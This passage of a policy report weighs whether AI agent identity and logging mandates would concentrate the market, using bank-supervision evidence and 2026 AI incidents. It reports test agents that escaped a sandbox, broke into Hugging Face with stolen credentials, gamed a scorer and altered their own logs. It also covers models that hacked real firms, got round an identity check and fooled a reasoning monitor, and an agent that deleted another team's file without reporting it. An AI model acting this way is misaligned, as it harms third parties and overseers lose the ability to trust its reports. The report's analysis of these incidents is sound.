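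Providers could also avoid a central issuer. In Nguyen and Husain's design, each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and swaps public keys with its partners. That works for the eight organisations in their simulation. If 1,000 providers and shops all dealt with one another directly, they would need 499,500 key swaps, so most would presumably pay a shared issuer instead.

### Costs without figures

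Nobody has measured the cost of verifying agents at every step of their work. Otsuka and colleagues list "operational sustainability" among five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes. They also cite an analysis that found 144 software identities for every human one inside companies. If each person had 144 agents and each agent's ID cost a dollar, the IDs would cost $144 per person.

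The Commission's cost study also left out what firms lose while they wait for certification, which could be more than the certificate costs. Yew and colleagues expect some firms to avoid the AI Act, for example by adding a person who approves the system's output so that it arguably no longer counts as AI. That could be cheaper for a small provider than complying, and cost surveys would not record it.

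The largest missing cost may be the revenue lost when customers give up because an app asks for their passport. If a tenth of customers left, and each would have brought in $100 a year, the provider would lose about $11 for every customer who stayed, several times what the vendor charges per user. The loss would probably be worse for a start-up, since people are more willing to show a passport to a company they have heard of.

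## The arguments for and against a market of few providers

If identity and logging mandates leave the market to a few large providers, AI agents could become safer or more dangerous. The case for few providers usually starts with the regulator's workload.

### Inspecting five firms or 200

A regulator with 100 examiner-weeks a year can do ten inspections if each takes ten examiner-weeks. That is enough to inspect each of five providers twice a year, but each of 200 providers only once in twenty years. Many start-ups will have closed or been sold before an examiner arrives.

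Rare inspections also weaken fines. One visit in twenty years means a 5% chance of inspection in any given year. If a start-up has $500,000, and an inspection would always find the violation and cost the firm everything, breaking the rules costs it an expected $25,000 a year. In the worked example, a provider with 1,000 users paid about $52,000 for the compliance service, so a founder who considered only the money would skip it. Raising the fine wouldn't help, because the firm can't pay more than it has.

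This arithmetic exaggerates the gain from concentration, because it assumes that a large provider takes no longer to inspect than a small one. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) estimated from the working hours of Federal Reserve supervisors that a 10% larger bank takes only 6% more staff time to supervise. At that rate, if five providers served all the users of the 200, each would be 40 times as large and would need about nine times the staff time (40 to the power 0.6), so the total work would fall by about three-quarters. If a small firm takes ten weeks to inspect, a large one would take 91. The regulator would then inspect each of the five about once every four and a half years, which is much better than once in twenty but still not close supervision.

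Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that doubling the hours supervisors spend on a bank lowers its chance of failing or getting a failing rating the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%.

After the 2008 crisis the Federal Reserve expanded its supervisory staff by about half and roughly halved the share of staff time spent on smaller banks. Risk fell at large banks but rose by more at small ones, so the average bank became riskier. That average counts every bank equally, and one large failure can do more damage than dozens of small ones, so the shift may still have been right. But a similar problem could arise in markets like coding agents, where a couple of firms dominate and many small ones remain, because a regulator would probably watch the leaders and neglect the rest.

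Better software might help inspectors more than having fewer firms to inspect. Software can read activity logs, and if automated checks cut an inspection from ten weeks to half a week, the same staff could inspect all 200 providers every year.

### More to lose

A provider that expects to earn $10 million a year for the next decade would lose all of it if the regulator cancelled its registration, while a firm that barely breaks even would lose very little. On this view, some market power is useful because it gives firms future profits to protect.

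It's less clear that mandates would create such profits. In the free-entry model, firms keep entering until nothing is left after fixed costs, so even the four firms that remain under a costly mandate make no profit. They have more to lose only if the fixed cost is a one-off that they have already paid. Each then earns 4 a year instead of 1, and would lose that income if the regulator shut it down. If the cost recurs every year, as audits and compliance staff do, the firm has no more to lose than before.

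Large firms can also afford safety staff. Ten safety engineers at $200,000 each cost 20 cents per user at a provider with 10 million users and $2,000 per user at a provider with 1,000 users. Some safety work, such as testing for attacks that trick an agent into misusing a customer's password, is useful at providers of any size, but the small provider will probably go without it.

### A race between rivals

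Providers may also take fewer risks when they have fewer rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a competition to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each of n teams gets a random level of capability between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).
2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
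3. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The enmity e runs from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. In equilibrium all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. The cost is that its AI becomes more likely to cause a disaster, by ε, in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

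s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ and e both equal to 1, that is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten.

The other two cases are when each team knows only its own capability (private) and when everyone knows everyone's (public). Putting an enmity of 0.5 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
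|---|---|---|
| Nothing, μ = 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Private, μ = 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Public, μ = 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nothing, μ = 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Private, μ = 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Public, μ = 5 | 10% | 22% |

The parameter μ sets how much skill matters relative to cutting precautions. When μ is 1, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in skill by dropping all its precautions. When μ is 5, skill matters much more and the risks are far lower. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

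Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. In their model, a lone team would choose full safety because it would have no reason to skimp.

That conclusion depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that full precautions remove all risk, so a careful monopolist can't have an accident, and that only the winner of the race can cause harm. It also assumes that teams don't answer to regulators, courts or customers, and that merging teams loses no skill or outside scrutiny.

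The model fits AI developers racing for a decisive lead better than it fits agent providers, who sell to different customers every day and can all make money at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive most of what businesses spend on model APIs, and none of them would leave the market over the cost of identity checks. A mandate that removed a hundred small agent providers would therefore do almost nothing to slow the race.

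### One AI project instead of several

The research group Forethought considers an extreme case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Merging the Western projects would remove the race between them, though teams inside the merged project might still race one another. It might also make the models harder to steal, because there would be fewer security systems to attack and more money to defend them.

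However, a single project would be a more valuable target and could provoke more serious attacks. China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up. Competition also benefits safety, since rivals have reason to examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Governments could regulate racing between projects without merging them.

Forethought tentatively thinks that merging AI projects would probably do more harm than good, mostly because it would concentrate power. Rules could limit a merged project's power, for example by letting many companies sell access to its models. But a government or the project itself could reverse those rules, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive.

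It would also be easier for a few firms to agree to slow down than for many. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. But firms that meet to negotiate a pause could use the same meetings to fix prices or keep out newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the big AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

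### Closing a firm that everyone uses

A regulator's ultimate threat is to shut a provider down, but that threat is weaker when the provider's users have nowhere else to go. If a provider with 1,000 users closes, they can move to a rival in an afternoon, but rivals may not have the computing capacity to take on 10 million, especially if they rent their models from the firm that just closed. Size alone doesn't weaken the threat, because the harm a bad provider does grows with its number of users, as does the disruption from closing it.

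Governments have been in this position with banks. *Survival of the Biggest* (Baron, Schularick and Zimmermann, 2026) uses the balance sheets of 11,600 banks in 17 rich countries from 1870 to 2016. Among banks whose shares had lost at least 90% of their value in a crisis, governments saved 64% of those that were among their country's five largest and 13% of those ranked sixth to twentieth. Without the rescues, the two groups would have survived at similar rates, about 14% and 13%.

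AI companies may be heading the same way. In late 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a "federal backstop". Leicht discusses this in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* as part of a wider trend of AI developers becoming too important to fail. US officials quickly ruled it out, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). But that is easy to say while the company is healthy, and the test would come if it were about to collapse while its agents were running payrolls.

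Rescuing a firm that has run out of money is different from tolerating one that breaks safety rules. A regulator can fine a large company heavily without closing it, as the EU's AI Act would allow. Governments could also make the threat of closure more credible by requiring providers to store users' settings and records in a format that rivals can load.

Large providers could also capture their regulator. A regulator with two or three firms to oversee would rely on them for technical knowledge, and its staff would have few other employers to move to. It would also have few other firms to check a provider's claims against. If one of 20 providers says a safeguard is impossible, the regulator can ask the other 19. Small firms lobby too, and the many exemptions for small banks suggest they do it well, but no single small firm is indispensable to the regulator.

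*Visibility into AI Agents* adds that one agent may offer services that different agencies regulate, such as financial and legal advice. A dominant provider could gain influence in several fields, and its conflicts of interest could go unregulated because no single agency covers them.

### Logs and power

An agent that handles a person's shopping, travel, email and banking produces a log that is close to a diary. At ten actions a day, six months of logs hold about 1,800 entries on each user. *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that agents may be easier to monitor than people because everything an agent does passes through one company, so that company or a government could use the logs for unjustified surveillance.

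If every provider is equally likely to be breached, splitting the market doesn't change the expected number of people whose logs leak. At a 1% chance per year, one provider with 10 million users exposes an expected 100,000 people, and so do ten providers with a million users each. But in the split market, a government that wants everyone's records has to pressure ten companies instead of one. And if people use different providers for different tasks, no provider has all of a person's logs.

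Governments could limit this power without limiting the size of firms. The paper suggests varying how much detail a regulator can see, from summary statistics to records that name individuals, and requiring an outside adjudicator to approve access to the most sensitive records. Independent trustees could also make decisions about the data on users' behalf. This would protect people from the regulator more than from the provider, which usually needs much of the data to run the agent.

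A more extreme worry concerns the companies that make the models. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power, because countries will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of one another in capability, which presumably limits what any of them can do alone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI progress sped up enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. These arguments are a reason to keep several leading developers roughly level, but they have little bearing on how many companies should sell products such as calendar assistants.

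### When everyone's agent stops at once

Suppose each provider is down 1% of the time, or about three and a half days a year, and that failures are independent. If one provider serves everyone, the whole market is down 1% of the time. If ten equal providers share the market, more than half of it is down only when at least six fail together. There are 210 ways to choose six providers out of ten, and the chance is about

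210 × 0.01⁶ × 0.99⁴ ≈ 2 in 10 billion

The chance of seven or more failing together adds almost nothing. But at least one of the ten would be down 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰), a total of about 35 days a year.

If all ten rely on one identity issuer, and shops refuse any agent whose ID they can't check, every agent stops when the issuer fails.

| Market | More than half down | At least one provider's users affected | A given user's agent down |
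|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Ten providers | 2 in 10 billion | 9.6% | 1% |
| Ten providers, one issuer that fails 0.1% of the time | 0.1% | 9.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten providers, one issuer that fails 1% of the time | 1% | 10.5% | 2.0% |

However many providers there are, the chance of a market-wide outage can't fall below the issuer's failure rate. Even if the issuer is ten times as reliable as the providers, a market-wide outage is about five million times as likely as it would be with independent providers. If the issuer is only as reliable as the providers, the chance of a market-wide outage returns to the monopoly's 1%, and each user is without an agent for roughly twice as much of the time. If every agent carried IDs from two independent issuers, each down 0.1% of the time, and shops accepted either, agents would be without a working ID only one millionth of the time.

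Market shares matter as well as the number of providers. If one provider has 55% of the market, its outages take down more than half the market, however many small rivals it has.

The case for many providers depends on simultaneous failures being worse than scattered ones. They often will be, since a hospital can borrow help from a neighbour only if the neighbour's agents still work. But a user waiting for a pair of shoes doesn't care whether other people's agents are also down, so one provider serves that user as well as ten equally reliable ones. If each provider is down 1% of the time and harm grows with the square of the share of the market that is down, ten independent providers cause about a ninth of the expected harm that one does. A single provider could match them by being down only 0.11% of the time, which may be achievable for a large company with good engineers.

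Outages are the simplest kind of failure. Agents built on the same model can also share a security flaw, and an attacker who finds it can use it against all of them while they seem to be working normally.

### What economists found about concentrated banking

Economists have argued for decades about a similar question in banking. Much of the older theory held that competition makes banks take more risk, because thin profits leave them little to protect. *Bank Concentration and Crises*, by Beck, Demirguc-Kunt and Levine, seemed to confirm part of this. In its data on 70 countries from 1980 to 1997, those with more concentrated banking systems were less likely to suffer a systemic crisis.

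The same study also found fewer crises in countries with fewer restrictions on bank competition and with institutions that encourage it. A concentrated market can therefore still be competitive, and three banks may behave quite differently if new rivals can challenge them than if the law protects them. For AI agents, concentration could be worse if it comes from an expensive mandate that keeps challengers out than if the same degree of concentration comes from better products.

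The theory has weaknesses too. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, call the evidence "mixed" and show that market power can instead increase risk. A bank with market power can charge more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest have reason to choose riskier projects. This mechanism has no obvious equivalent for AI agents, since a provider doesn't lend to its users.

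Baron and colleagues give the most direct reply to the cross-country result, using much longer records. They call a system dominated by large banks if the top five hold at least half of all assets. Such systems were as likely as others to have a crisis, and their economies did worse when one came. Before crises, the top five's loans grew 4.6 percentage points faster than other banks' in systems dominated by large banks, and 3.7 points slower elsewhere. This is consistent with banks taking more risk when they expect a rescue, but doesn't prove that they did. The top five also gained market share in crises, so crises left the system more dependent on them.

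*Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová, 2015) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection between competition and stability in either direction, though the results depended on how researchers defined both terms. *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry* (Corbae and Levine, 2024) found that competition makes US banks more fragile, but that better governance and stricter limits on borrowing can prevent this. That is probably the most useful lesson for AI agents, because it suggests regulating risky behaviour directly and leaving the number of firms alone. The comparison is limited, however, because banks fail when they run out of money or depositors panic, and shopping agents usually fail in other ways.

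### Where the two sides part

A market of few providers may be safer against fraud, because a criminal needs only one careless provider. If each provider has an independent 1% chance of careless identity checks, the chance that at least one is careless is 5% with five providers, 9.6% with ten and 87% with 200. The same kind of calculation favours many providers when the danger is that all of them fail at once, so people worried about outages can reach the opposite conclusion. Self-hosted agents weaken the fraud argument for concentration, since a criminal who can run an open-weight model doesn't need a provider.

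The sides also disagree about whether supervisors use the access they have when there are few firms. Visiting each of five providers twice a year achieves little if examiners miss the problems or their superiors won't act on them. The record of enforcement against large firms can help settle this, as can any evidence that large AI companies have fewer serious incidents than small ones relative to the amount of business they do.

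The calculation of failure risk assumes that providers fail independently. The case for many providers is much weaker if firms that look separate share a model maker, a cloud company or an identity issuer. Past outages and security breaches can show how often such firms fail together.

The arguments are often about different layers of the market. The race model concerns the companies that train models, the workload argument concerns agent providers, and the most dangerous single point of failure may be an identity issuer. Someone could consistently want few model makers, many agent providers and several interchangeable issuers. Mandates could easily produce few providers and one issuer instead, and leave the race between model makers unchanged.

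## Whether large firms have been better overseen

Frequent inspections can achieve little, as they did at HSBC's American bank. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2012 that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had examined the bank's anti-money-laundering work nearly four dozen times between 2005 and early 2010. The examiners told the bank to correct at least 83 problems, but the OCC took no enforcement action during that period.

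### Two very large banks

According to the US Justice Department, at least $881 million from Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers passed through HSBC's American bank. The bank had put Mexico in its lowest risk category, so it left more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican business unmonitored. HSBC settled for $1.9 billion in December 2012 under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors filed charges but promised to drop them if the bank improved over five years. They dropped the charges in 2017. Nobody at HSBC faced charges over the laundering.

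TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, among other crimes, and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion. From January 2018 to April 2024 it left about $18.3 trillion in transactions unmonitored, 92% of its total volume. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one of them bribed staff with gift cards. TD's managers had kept the anti-money-laundering budget flat while the bank grew. US regulators had already fined the bank $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report suspicious payments linked to a Ponzi scheme.

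A bank can't run without a ledger, so TD already had a record of every one of these payments, and a logging mandate would have added nothing. But the bank lacked the staff and software to examine its records, and its supervisors took years to make it fix this.

### Punishment and size

First Bank of Delaware lost its charter in the same crackdown, but HSBC kept its own. In 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told the Senate that some banks had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". Holder later denied that any bank was too big to prosecute. But *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, found that Holder's department had overruled its own money-laundering section, which wanted to prosecute HSBC. It also found that British officials had raised concerns about how a prosecution would affect the financial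 system. Political opponents of the administration wrote the report, but they drew on internal Treasury records.

Garrett (2014), a law professor, found in *Too Big to Jail* that large companies tend to get deferred prosecution or similar agreements, while most of the companies that prosecutors convict are small.

North Dade, a Florida credit union with five employees and $4.1 million in assets, is a useful comparison with HSBC. In 2014 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit fined it $300,000 for anti-money-laundering failures, and regulators closed it a few months later. The fine was about 7% of North Dade's assets, while HSBC's payment was about 0.07% of its assets. But North Dade had handled around $2 billion in payments in 2013, mostly for money-transfer firms. Its fine came to about 1.5 cents for every $100 it handled, while HSBC paid about 28 cents for every $100 of unmonitored transfers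 from Mexico. HSBC paid more by that measure, but it avoided closure, the punishment that a firm's owners fear most.

TD's case shows that regulators can hurt a very large bank without closing it. Along with the fine, the OCC barred TD's two US banks from growing beyond $434 billion in total assets. A regulator could similarly freeze a large agent provider's number of users until it fixed its logging. Existing users would keep their agents, but the provider would lose its growth, which is probably worth more to an AI company than to a bank.

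### How much laundered money the checks catch

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities worldwide seized perhaps 0.2% of it. Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) found that EU authorities froze 2.2% of estimated criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%. *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) estimated that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs banks and businesses more than a hundred times the sum recovered.

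These figures count seizures, so they miss crimes that people never tried because the money would have been hard to move. The totals used as denominators are also very rough. The figures don't separate large banks from small ones, so they can't show which were better at catching criminals.

The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, surveyed 19 banks in 2018. In one year, they had together spent $2.4 billion on anti-money-laundering and sanctions compliance, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank that kept track, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. The group wants lighter reporting rules, and a report that nobody follows up today may still help an investigation years later. Even so, it would be hard to argue from these numbers that a few firms with big compliance departments make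 crime easy to find.

### Customers the banks dropped

After its settlement with prosecutors, HSBC's American bank had to show that it was taking fewer risks. It had already ended 109 relationships with foreign banks. Other banks did much the same, a practice called de-risking, in which a bank drops a whole class of customers because checking them costs more than the bank earns from them.

Correspondent banks hold accounts for foreign banks so that those banks can make payments abroad. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) uses SWIFT payment-message data to show that the number of active correspondents fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Later figures from the Bank for International Settlements put the fall at 22% by the end of 2019. The banks withdrew most from countries with weak governance and weak controls on illicit money. The value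 of payments kept rising, so more money passed through fewer banks.

Firms that send migrants' money home also lost bank accounts. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, 28% of these firms and 45% of the shops that act for them could no longer get banking services.

For *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018), GAO interviewed 12 firms that sent money to Haiti, Liberia, Nepal or Somalia. All 12 had lost bank accounts in the previous ten years, and nine, including all four that served Somalia, had turned to channels outside the banking system, such as cash couriers. So some payments did move out of banks' view, although the sample was small and GAO chose countries where the problem was likely to be severe. The US Treasury could not say how much money had moved, because its data didn't distinguish transfers made through banks from other transfers.

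Large banks looked safer after they dropped these customers, but part of the risk had moved to places where nobody measured it. The same could happen with AI agents. A large provider facing heavy penalties would refuse suspicious users and its logs would show less misuse, but those users could run an open-weight model at home.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Large AI companies caused some of the most serious agent incidents of 2026. The best known began when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI (2026), it ran the test without the filters that normally block such attacks, in an environment with no direct internet access. The agents escaped through a flaw they found and broke into Hugging Face.

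Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' records at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they counted about 1,200 agents, including the 700 or so that joined the attack, that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board.

OpenAI's first statement described the attack as an attempt to get the test's answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task, and that they then spent days on the scorer. Part of that effort went into altering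 the logs of their own actions.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the break-in was flagged by its monitoring system, which uses AI models to sort security alerts. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

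OpenAI had earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a few days before the attack, agents overloaded an internal software store and caused an outage. An investigation later showed that agents had compromised the store. In its August report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Like TD, it had full records on its own systems, but nobody read them in time.

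Identity checks helped little. The agents used stolen credentials, including other people's accounts on four outside services, and relayed traffic through one of those accounts. If each account had been tied to a passport, investigators would have found its innocent owner. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, but the log did not show whose agents they were or whether they ran on a hosted or an open-weight model. OpenAI's internal access controls were of some use, since the alert on 19 July concerned unusual "identity-related" activity, but it came only after the victim had gone public.

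### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. In all four, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

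| Incident | Who noticed | Did identity checks help? | Did logs help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hardly, since the agents used stolen credentials | Yes, at both companies |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a company whose name matches a fictional target | Anthropic, in its July review | No sign of it | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious software package | The package registry removed it, and Anthropic later traced it to Claude | They slowed the model down | Yes |
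| An internal research model breaks into an unrelated company, then stops | Anthropic, in its July review | No sign of it | Yes |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Anthropic, in August | No sign of it | Yes, but the first search missed it |

The victims did little to help detect these incidents. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations described in its July report, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest of those three incidents dated from April. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months.

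The Mythos 5 case is the most informative about identity. To publish its package, the model needed an account, which required an email address, and the first email provider it tried required a phone number. Mythos 5 could not find a free number or get money for one, so the check worked. It then found another email provider that required no identifying information and published the package anyway. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. If an identity rule covers only some services, agents will turn to the others, and a model working for many hours has plenty of time to look for them.

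Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because Claude's written reasoning kept treating the internet as a simulation. In September, after re-running parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic also tested a newer monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. A regulator with the same log might have made the same mistake.

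The three July incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. Comparing large and small providers would require similar rates from small providers, but none seems to have published one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes a further case found by outside testers, in which the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 during a test that deliberately gave the model internet access.

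All of these agents were in tests with safeguards switched off, and small agent providers don't usually run tests like that. The incidents are therefore better evidence about the companies that make models than about the sale of shopping or coding agents. Few of the mandates would have applied to these tests. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market.

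### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

A more systematic comparison came in December 2026 from Gray Swan, a security start-up that tests AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, where the user asks the agent to free space in a shared file store, one agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

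| Model | Maker | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and they also lead in business spending on models, which gives some support to the view that the leading firms behave better. But Google is much larger than either and made the model that cheated most. Its worst result is nearly eight times its best, so a customer learns more from knowing the model than from knowing the company. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists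 Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, among the makers of the open-weight models that did badly.

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large for margins of that width to explain. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. Results also depend on the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the UK institute tested in July tried to cheat at least sometimes on its cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

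The benchmark scores models, and providers of any size can rent the same models. A two-person company that builds its agent on GPT-6.2 Astra presumably gets most of Astra's good behaviour, while a large software company that chooses Gemini 3.8 Flash to save money gets an agent that cheats often. A rule about which models may handle risky tasks would do more to prevent this kind of misconduct than a rule that reduced the number of providers.

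### Records and staff

Large providers do have an advantage after something goes wrong. OpenAI published a 37-page account of the July attack and gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, which METR and Redwood used to write 91 pages of analysis. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A start-up that kept no logs, or had nobody to read them, could not have done this, and its incidents would probably never have become public.

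A firm doesn't have to be large to respond well to an intrusion, though. Hugging Face is far smaller than OpenAI, and it found the intruder, contained it and used AI to rebuild the timeline in hours instead of the days it would have expected. AI can do much of the reading that once needed a large staff, so the advantage of a big compliance department is probably shrinking.

The large companies also controlled what outsiders could see. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to the week from 7 to 13 July, although the activity leading up to the attack began in May. Its report left out the prompt it gave the agents. Anthropic gave METR wider access, including to transcripts from outside the incident period and to staff, who are allowed to share confidential information. Both companies deserve credit for letting outsiders in, but they did so voluntarily. A logging mandate that gave regulators a right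 to the records would help most here, provided it covered agents still in testing.

Such a mandate would have to specify where the log is kept. In July the agents themselves tried to rewrite the records, although the usual worry is that a dishonest provider will do so. A chain of hashes exposes a changed entry only if the agent can't reach the software that writes the chain.

### Agents outside any provider

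Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face thought its attacker might be using an open-weight model. If it had been, OpenAI would not have raised an alert on 19 July, METR would have had no transcripts, and the culprit would probably not have been identified. The only record would have been the 17,000 events that Hugging Face logged itself.

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can delete the agent's log. Hardly any of the mandates would bind such a person, and people who plan fraud would ignore them all. So a mandate on providers produces no record of these agents until they contact someone else, such as a shop, a bank or a cloud company that rents out machines. Only the activity logs kept by those recipients exist regardless of who runs the agent.

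Cloud companies may be the best place to check for very large attacks. OpenAI gave some of its agents far larger computing budgets than its customers can buy. A home computer couldn't run hundreds of agents for days, but it could run a single agent carrying out a romance scam.

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. The gap in hacking was longer, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). On that estimate, by about February 2027 anyone could download a model that hacks as well as the best public models of July 2026. The unreleased prototype that led the Hugging Face attack was stronger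 than those, so matching it would take longer.

The open-weight models Gray Swan tested cheated in at least 16.6% of runs, which makes this more troubling. An honest person who runs one at home has an agent that is more likely to misbehave than GPT-6.2 Astra, and no company monitors it.

Self-hosted models also have defensive uses. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, it sent the attacker's commands to leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. It now advises other defenders to have such a model ready in advance. A mandate that made self-hosting illegal or impractical would take that option away from defenders,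 while attackers could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

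## Whether shared providers and identity issuers fail together

The case for having many agent providers depends on them failing at different times. But rival firms often buy from the same supplier, and three of the largest outages since 2024 began at such suppliers.

| Outage | Cause | Reach | Duration | Alternative for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | 8.5 million Windows machines | Hours for many, ten days to reach 99% | None on the crashed machines |
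| Amazon Web Services (AWS), October 2025 | Error in software that maintains address records | Slack, Snapchat, Atlassian and many others | About 14.5 hours | Yes, for those with copies of their data in another region |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized file for detecting bots | Most of its core traffic | About 3 hours for most traffic, under 6 in all | Hard to reach, since most customers couldn't log in |

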